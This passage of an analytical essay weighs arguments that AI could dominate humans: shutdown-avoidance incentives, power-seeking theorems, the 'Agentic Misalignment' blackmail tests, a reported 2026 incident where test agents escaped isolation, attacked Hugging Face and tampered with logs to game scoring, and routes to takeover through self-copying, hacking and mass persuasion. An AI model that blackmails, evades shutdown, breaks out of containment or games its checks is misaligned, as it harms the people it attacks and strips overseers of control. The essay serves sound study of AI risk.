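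The elephants are good evidence against the motive that the popular version of the argument attributes to machines. According to Boudry and Friederich, optimists conclude that intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten humans, but intelligence made by humans would not. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because competition could shape AI systems somewhat as natural selection shaped animals, and a machine might come into conflict with people without any drive to dominate them.

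### Shutdown as an obstacle

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things as means to those goals. Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence, and his list of such means includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Russell summarizes the idea as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes it as the most prominent argument for expecting dominant AI.

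Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to an agent, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 points. If it disables the switch, it loses 2 points but is certain to finish, so it gets 98. An agent that picks the option with the higher expected score disables the switch, even if it has no fear of death and no wish to rule anyone.

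This result assumes that the agent cares only about the task, knows that someone might switch it off, and can plan far enough ahead to prevent it. It also assumes that tampering works. If there is more than an 8% chance that people will catch the attempt and shut the agent down for it, the expected value of tampering falls below 90 and the agent does better to leave the switch alone. The same happens if training has taught the agent to count tampering as a loss of more than 8. Supervision can therefore remove the motive to tamper, but only while the agent expects supervision to succeed.

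LeCun gave Russell two answers in an online debate in 2019. The first was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. The second was that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The first answer is right about small tasks, which is why Ngo's argument requires large-scale goals. An agent whose goal is to keep a company growing never finishes. The second answer assumes that engineers can put the safeguards into the goal, but they don't write a modern model's goals directly.

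### When a machine would accept the off switch

An agent might also have a reason to let humans switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

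Suppose the robot's planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting regardless is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human allows the action if it is good and vetoes it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving the switch working is therefore worth 4 more than acting regardless, because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good, which the robot is uncertain about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

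The proof assumes that the human chooses correctly. If *p* is the probability that the action is good and *e* is the chance that the human chooses wrongly, waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting regardless is worth 20*p* − 10. Waiting is therefore better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting regardless | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot acts regardless |
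|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

A confident robot is therefore less likely to defer to people who make mistakes. Sometimes that is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would be just as unlikely to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes a drawback to making a robot less confident than the evidence warrants, which is that a robot that keeps stopping to ask is of little use.

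The human also has to know enough about the situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the machine each have only part of the relevant information, and finds new reasons for the machine to disable the switch. For example, a machine might have information that a fire alarm is faulty, while its owner can only hear it ringing. The owner would rationally press the off switch, and the machine would serve the owner's interests by preventing it. This matters more as machines become more capable, because they will more often have information that their supervisors lack.

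Most important, the robot's objective has to be what is good for the human. The agent with the task worth 100 gets no useful information from being switched off, because the human's reason for pressing the button has no bearing on its objective. The off-switch game is therefore a design for engineers to aim for rather than a prediction of what ordinary training will produce.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

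The shutdown example involves one agent with one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) considered many possible goals. They used a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states, each of which gives a reward. A goal is a list of those rewards, and an optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A, or in room B. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the agent does better to stay on. If there were 99 places to end up besides the off state, being switched off would be best in only one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases where one choice leads to everything that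 another offers, apart from a change of labels, and possibly more. Of the ways of shuffling the rewards that make one choice better than the other, at least half favour the choice with more options.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula averages over possible goals, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

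The theorem counters the claim that only an instinct could make a machine avoid shutdown. In the model, agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown because it rules out every other option. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The original theorem covers only perfect planners, which real systems are not. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to many other ways of making decisions.

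The philosopher David Thorstad, who also criticised the intelligence explosion, objects that counting shuffled goals is a poor way to tell which goals an agent is likely to have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but it isn't luck that he helps her, because his upbringing gave him his values. Adding further crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

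He also shows how much the result depends on what counts as an option. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world in the model, so the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If that prediction is fair, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would see counting sheep as much like being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, in the original result as well.

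Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but it may be hard to find one that does not reward the wrong kind of power-seeking. So the theorem shows that resisting shutdown requires no special drive, but it can't provide the probability that premise 5 requires.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

To test instrumental convergence, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants in *Instrumental Divergence* that a superintelligent agent's desires might be drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what could still be predicted about its choices. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that lead to more choices later, and, in many situations, choices that preserve its present desires.

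The second bias appears in a game that offers five prizes, one a day, and ends when the agent takes one. If the agent's desires are random, the first prize is its favourite one time in five, so it waits on the first day 80% of the time. But preferring further choices is different from preferring to survive. If one option is safe but ends the game, and the other is a round of Russian roulette followed by the same choice again, the bias favours the roulette. It is also unclear whether getting rid of humans would give an agent more choices, since humans constantly require it to make decisions.

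Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false" and gives only weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. But he also proves that an agent with random desires and *n* options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one. If one of four options was disabling the people in charge, the agent would have at least a one-in-eight chance of choosing it. This minimum shrinks quickly as options are added, and real agents don't have random desires, but the calculation shows that an agent can be dangerous without a general bias towards power.

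Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so can't be failing to pursue it. They may be right about what rationality requires, but their argument is less useful for predicting what an agent will do if it can foresee the change. While the agent still has the goal, it can see that dropping it would leave the task undone.

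Thorstad objects more broadly that people treat three claims as one: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The second claim does not follow from the first, nor the third from the second. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and expecting to fail is only part of the reason.

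He is also right that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but almost harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a machine must place far too little weight on what happens to humans (a very small *w* in the reservoir example), or so much on something else that it outweighs harm to humans (a very large *G*).

Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad thinks current models understand morality too well to make such mistakes. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it said it would not and explained why unnecessary harm was wrong. But GPT-4o was only answering a question, and an agent under pressure to finish a task may behave differently. There is now evidence about how such agents behave.

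### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of invented companies. In the best-known test, the model's goal was to promote American competitiveness. It read that an executive whose plans conflicted with this goal was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

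When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, the blackmail almost disappeared. When the company planned to replace the model with one that had the same goal, many models still resorted to blackmail, though less often. The shutdown calculation can't explain this, because the successor would have finished the task. The models may have learned self-preservation from human writing, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

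Anthropic pointed out that the tests were artificial. They gave the model few options besides failing or doing harm, and they put the information about the affair next to the threat of shutdown, which made its use obvious. Anthropic also said it knew of no harmful behaviour of this kind in actual use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compared research on scheming AI with 1970s studies that credited apes with language, which relied too much on anecdotes and generous interpretations of the animals' behaviour.

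The contrived scenario does not fully explain the blackmail, however. Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote down whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. If it had been playing along with an obvious test, the difference should have gone the other way. The rates still can't be read as forecasts, because such a situation rarely arises in office work, whether done by people or AI.

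### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents behaved in ways nobody had scripted while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

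METR found that the hundreds of agents that attacked another company were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI's earlier account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers by the intended route. They attacked the company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

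The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active in the group, more than 90% took part. At least one refused, and the copy of the report on LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, includes the reasoning in which it called another agent's actions malicious. This counts against Thorstad's argument from moral understanding, because the agents could tell that the attack was wrong, much as GPT-4o could tell that giving people tumours was wrong, and nearly all of them still took part.

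The incident fits the theory of instrumental goals in some ways and contradicts it in others. The agents sought information, access and allies, none of which was their final goal. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the agents often showed no self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the task, which an agent pursuing only its own score would have had little reason to do. Others pressed them to volunteer for the good of the group.

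METR's investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

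The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped their closed test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the agents' motives and how training and deployment gave rise to them.

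Neither the blackmail tests nor the break-in shows hostility, in the sense of valuing harm to humans for its own sake. A hostile system would have reason to harm people even when doing so served no other goal. The agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known that OpenAI was not checking their methods. In the blackmail tests, the threats nearly vanished when the scenario included neither the conflict nor the planned replacement. The agents pursued a goal past the limits that people had set, and reward-seeking of the kind measured in o3 would produce much the same behaviour.

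The break-in is still some evidence for premise 5, because Hugging Face had to deal with a real attack whatever the motive. But the agents' goals were small and ended with the test. Conflict with a system would threaten humanity's position only if the system had a much larger and more lasting goal, and the break-in did not reveal one.

### Trade and legal rights

Even a machine with a large goal of its own might prefer peace. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power without trying to destroy every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. States also gain by trading with each other, and a machine might gain by trading with humans.

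Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They observe that the law does not currently protect AI systems, so people may switch them off or retrain them whenever they like. A capable system whose goals differed from people's would have reason to attack first, and people who foresaw this would have reason to disable it first. Both sides would be better off if neither acted, but neither could trust the other.

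The table gives made-up values for the machine. The humans' values are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the machine does | If humans keep the peace | If humans strike |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keeps the peace, with trade | 5 | 0 |
| Strikes | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, the machine does better by striking whatever the humans do. It gets 4 instead of 3 if they keep the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if they strike. The same is true for the humans, so both strike and get 1, instead of the 3 each would get if both kept the peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. If trade raises the value of peace to 5, the machine does better by keeping the peace as long as it expects the humans to do so.

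Salib and Goldstein argue that such trade requires giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A promise to pay a machine is worth little if people can take the money back or delete the machine once it has done the work. The rights are meant to protect people by giving the machine something to lose, so the case for them does not depend on whether the machine feels anything.

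The arrangement would fail if the machine feared a human strike too much. With the values in the table, peace is the machine's better choice only if it thinks the chance of a human strike is below 50%. At 20%, peace is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and striking is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. At 60%, peace is worth 2 and striking is worth 2.2. Rights that a government might revoke after the next election would therefore give the machine only limited reassurance.

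It would also fail if humans had too little to offer. Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or do 100 repairs, while a person can write one report or do five repairs. The machine gives up one report for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report, so both gain if the machine trades the person half a report for each repair. But these gains don't guarantee the person a living, because the land that feeds people might be worth more as a site for solar panels. If trade adds less than 1 to the value of peace in the table, the machine is better off striking.

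The third danger is that striking becomes too attractive. If a machine grew strong enough to take what it wanted at little risk, its payoff from striking might rise from the 4 in the table to 6, more than the 5 it would get from trade. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might therefore work best between parties of roughly equal strength, so people would need to establish the rights, and a record of respecting them, before they depended on them for protection. Premise 6 covers whether machines could become that strong.

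Machines could dominate humans without attacking them. If they had property rights, they could save, invest and buy land for as long as they ran, and might come to own most of the economy without breaking a contract.

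## Whether machines could win and keep control

Premise 6, that machines will have the power to prevail, is about resources as much as intelligence. A machine with an excellent plan for getting something people oppose could still fail, because people control the electricity, money and soldiers the plan requires.

### Intelligence and power

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that intelligence is only one of the things that help anyone gain power. Others include money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and an AI system may have little of any of them. Among humans, the advantage of intelligence seems modest. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. One brilliant person also does not replace a large organisation. The Manhattan Project,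 which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

This is good evidence that a single machine somewhat cleverer than any human would not take over the world. It is weaker evidence about a million such machines working together, which would be more like the Manhattan Project than like von Neumann. Grace accepts this, and thinks the outcome probably depends on how much total thinking the machines do and how much of it they direct at gaining power.

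However many machines there were, they would need several things that people now hold.

| What control requires | Who holds it now | How machines might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power companies and governments, whose staff run and repair the plants | Run the plants, or get people to keep running them |
| Chips | A few companies, which all rely on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced chips | Automate the supply chain, or take over existing data centres |
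| Factories and mines | Companies and their workers | Replace the workers with robots, or hire them |
| Money | People, companies and states, since the law does not let AI systems own property | Spend through someone else's account, or gain property rights |
| Human cooperation | Governments, employers and others whom people trust or obey | Persuade, pay or threaten people |
| Force | Armies and police under human command | Control the weapons, or the people who command them |

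AI systems own none of these things, although they already help to run several. They would not have to acquire each one separately, because people who cooperated with them could provide the rest. Dictators rule because enough people obey them, including those who run the power stations and guard the borders. A machine could in principle rule the same way, without any robots.

### Machines that need people

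Richards and colleagues argue that machines need people too much to turn on them. People mine the metals, build the chips, lay the cables and maintain the power stations. A superintelligent machine would presumably know this and try to preserve humanity, which would be as necessary to it as oxygen-producing plants are to humans. Machines could end this dependence only through a fully automated economy, and Richards and colleagues argue that people could notice the danger and intervene at every major step towards one. They also expect these steps to take a long time. Software improves quickly because copying it is almost instant and computers can do much of the optimising, but neither is true of robots.

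Automation is still patchy, and nobody has come close to automating the whole chain from the mine to the data centre. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has used robots to build other robots for more than two decades, in a plant that can run unattended for up to 30 days. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in the world's factories in 2024. But most of these robots repeat fixed motions in surroundings that engineers arranged for them, and people still deliver materials, repair breakdowns and design the next product. Making advanced chips is much harder to automate. One of ASML's chip-printing machines has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers.

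Some forecasters expect this to change quickly. In 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario called *AI 2027*. It has robots running AI-designed factories as early as 2028, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025). Even then, an economy would need far more than a few such factories to run without people.

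AI has run some infrastructure for years under supervision. In 2018 Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. A separate check rejected any settings that broke safety limits, and the operators could take back control at any time. They could lose that ability even if the system didn't change, for instance if the company cut their jobs or they forgot how to run the cooling themselves.

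A checkpoint protects people only if they stop there. Whoever automates a port or a mine first usually profits, while the danger comes later and falls on everyone. If 20 countries could each take a dangerous step, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A treaty could improve the odds by making each country's restraint depend on the others'. Supply bottlenecks also help. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, so a few governments can decide who gets them, as the United States and the Netherlands already do with China.

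Dependence also protects people less than the comparison with plants suggests. It lasts only until machines can do the work themselves, and it doesn't prevent the dependent side from being in charge. Humans can't live without plants, but they clear forests and decide which crops grow where, and plantation owners controlled the enslaved people they depended on. A machine that needed power engineers, miners and chip workers would also need the farmers who fed them, but it would not need the rest of humanity or need any of these workers to be free. Dependence is therefore a good reason to doubt that machines would kill everyone soon, but it gives little reason to doubt that they could dominate.

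### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with another species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained tools.

They distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations adapt to those products. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used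 tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly they could learn on real roads.

This bears on premise 6 because AI can do harm or gain power only where somebody uses it. In a September 2025 update in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a machine that doubled its intelligence would still lack a banking licence. They also think that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Similarly, banks can't be sure that every clerk is honest, so they require two people to approve a large transfer.

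The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Kokotajlo's group, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that the speed limits are strict. The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

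Radiology supports their case. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models and has hired more radiologists, according to Prospect.

The adoption figures are old, however, and some organisations have since moved much faster, as OpenAI's researchers did with agents in the summer of 2026. Software companies can adopt agents more quickly than hospitals because a bad change to a program is easier to undo than a bad operation. But hospitals, banks and power companies all run on software, so their caution may not keep AI out of the systems they depend on.

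Unreliability is a further obstacle. Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-written by Narayanan and Kapoor that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. The same arithmetic would apply to a plan to seize power, though an agent that could notice and correct its mistakes would do better. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Whether any assistant passes that test depends largely on how often it may fail and still count as working.

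Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position since. Their *At a glance* lists, among the essays for 2026, one arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. But they admitted in the 2025 update that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress makes that admission more important now than when they made it.

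They also look ahead only to a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They don't claim that progress will stop there, and they say they don't know what comes next. Their essay is therefore a strong objection to the prediction that machines will soon dominate humans, but it does little to refute the claim that engineers could eventually build machines that do. External limits also hold only while people keep them in place. For example, a bank might drop the second signature because its AI has never made a mistake.

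### Many systems with different goals

Asking whether "the machines" could win assumes they would be on the same side. Grace describes a future in which some AI systems trade shares, some make films, some direct traffic, and others try to maximize Walmart's profits or win an election for the Democrats. They would have no obvious reason to unite against people, and most of their thinking would go into their jobs. If AI did 10% of the world's thinking and directed 1% of that at gaining power, the attempt would use a thousandth of the world's thinking.

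Grace also argues that the usual case for AI risk proves too much, because it would apply to corporations. A large company pursues goals that differ from the public's, has abilities no individual has, and seeks money and influence. Companies cause real problems, but people have mostly kept them under control, partly because employees can refuse an order or report it to the police. A company staffed by AI agents would lack this safeguard unless the agents were also willing to refuse.

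It is hard to say how independent different systems would be. Thousands of agents may be copies of one model and share its faults, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Divisions among machines also wouldn't necessarily help people. Rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, to which they invited no Africans. Although they remained rivals, they controlled nearly the whole continent by 1914.

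AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes that most colonised countries eventually became independent, which is a more hopeful reading of such history. But colonial governments needed local workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could withdraw their help. Machines that no longer needed people would not have that weakness, so the many-systems objection is strongest when combined with the dependence argument.

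### Routes that need no robots

Copying themselves would be the quickest way for machines to increase their numbers, as long as they had chips to run the copies. A data centre with 100,000 chips could run 625,000 agents if every eight chips could run 50 at once. Because the agents don't sleep, they would work as many hours as about 2.6 million people with 40-hour weeks, which is many times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. But they would depend on the building's security, because anyone able to cut its power could stop all of them at once.

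Agents that broke into other computers could gain chips, money and information that nobody had granted them, which would make them less dependent on one building. Keeping that access would be harder, since owners can disconnect a machine or restore it from a backup. In May 2021, criminals broke into the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. The attack caused fuel shortages and the company paid a ransom, but the criminals never ran the pipeline. Machines could likewise do enormous damage without gaining lasting control, and a large attack would give people a strong reason to act together against them.

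Successful persuasion would not provoke that reaction. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues casts some doubt on this. Participants answered quiz questions for money while either a language model or a person paid for success tried to influence their answers. The model was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost participants money. But the human persuaders were not trained professionals and little was at stake, so the experiment does not refute the prediction.

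The number of people a system reaches may matter more than its skill. If it talks to 100 million people and one in 10,000 is willing to help it, it has 10,000 helpers. The means to reach people already exist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, describes parts of the internet filling up with AI agents that run social media accounts and talk to each other. Grace imagines very persuasive systems that claim to be an oppressed minority, creating a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power. Richards and colleagues would respond as companies do to phishing emails, by training people and building software to detect manipulation. This should help against crude attempts, but people might not suspect an adviser that had served them well for years.

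People may also hand over decisions without being manipulated. In what AI Impacts calls "loss of control via inferiority", AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people let them make most decisions and no longer steer the future. One reply is that people have rarely lost power to software that outperforms them. Another is that AI systems would have to compete for users, who could abandon any that proved untrustworthy. A driver who follows a navigation app, for example, still chooses the destination and will soon notice if the app picks bad routes. Competition is a weaker safeguard when results take longer to appear. A government that follows an AI system's advice on pensions may not find out for thirty years whether the advice was good.

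### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many sensible decisions of this kind could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no machine ever seeks power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but at least as much because none of these systems has ever been able to work without people.

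In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers as pay, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Cafés sell coffee because the people who want it have wages. If machines did the work, people would lose those wages, and businesses would produce whatever the new holders of money wanted.

Suppose people do 90% of the spending in an economy of size 100, and later only 20% in an economy ten times as large. Their spending rises from 90 to 200, so they are richer but have much less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Now suppose that demand from data centres and automated factories has also raised the price of land tenfold, from 1 to 10 per unit. People's total spending could once have bought 90 units of land and can now buy only 20. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming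 economy, could start this way.

Governments could change in a similar way. A state that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reason to educate and listen to them. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less, and can often buy the loyalty of the elite and the army instead. Taxes on AI companies could put many more governments in that position. Automating the police and army would also remove a protection against tyranny, since human officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

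The obvious remedies can create the same problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

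The argument is weakest where it assumes that people would notice they were losing power and fail to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead lead voters to elect governments that halt automation while votes still matter. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that countries holding back could fall behind their rivals. AI might also help people keep control. Someone could ask a well-aligned assistant whether a policy would weaken them, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

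Oil states are examples of the political half of this mechanism, but the economic half has no precedent. Labour's share of American output stayed around 60% for over a century of automation, although none of the earlier machines could compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work.

### Whether this would be dominance by machines

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst version of their scenario to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems that they neither understand nor influence. This resembles the conclusion of the apex predator argument, but whether machines would be the ones dominating depends on whose aims the systems served.

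If AI systems had aims of their own and came to run nearly everything, their aims would prevail, and they would dominate humans even if they had never attacked anyone. If the machines obeyed a few owners, those owners would dominate everyone else. Nobody's aims might prevail if each machine did exactly what its company or ministry asked, but competition forced companies and ministries to ask for things that harmed people. People would then have lost control without machines becoming an apex predator.

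*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many systems rather than one. This makes it mostly a separate route to a similar outcome. Gradual loss of control does not require machines to have unintended values, look down on people or act against them, so someone who rejects premises 3 to 5 still has to address it.

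Gradual disempowerment would also make premise 6 easier to satisfy. If people had already given machines control of factories, bank accounts and weapons for ordinary commercial and military reasons, a machine with hostile aims that would lose a conflict today might win one easily, or not need one.

### Signs that people are losing leverage

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of their leverage, because they may be able to stop whenever they like. Wages can also mislead. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Better measures would track how much institutions still need people and how easily people can reverse a decision to rely on machines. The table includes several measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose and others that follow from the dependence argument.

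| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of national output falls far below its usual level | Businesses need people's work less, so strikes have less effect |
| AI systems spend large sums without anyone approving the purchases | People have less say in what the economy produces |
| Most tax revenue comes from AI companies instead of wages and consumer spending | Governments have less reason to listen to citizens |
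| Armies and police forces replace most of their staff with machines | Fewer people can refuse an order |
| Laws become too complex for anyone to follow without AI | People depend on AI to understand or challenge their government |
| Robots build and repair power stations, chip factories and other robots | Machines could keep going without people |

Most of these observations could have other causes. Labour's share might fall, for instance, because a few people had become extremely rich, which would be a different problem. The last observation is the hardest to explain another way, because dependence would then no longer protect anyone.

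A failed attempt to withdraw an AI system would be more direct evidence, particularly if the people in charge wanted to switch it off but found that too much relied on it. Institutions could test their reliance on AI before an emergency, as hospitals test their backup generators by simulating a power cut. A bank or a ministry could switch off its AI systems for a day and measure how much of the usual work its staff could still do. If that share fell every year, the institution would be finding it harder to do without the systems, even if it could still switch them off.

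## Who holds the fear, who rejects it, and what that shows

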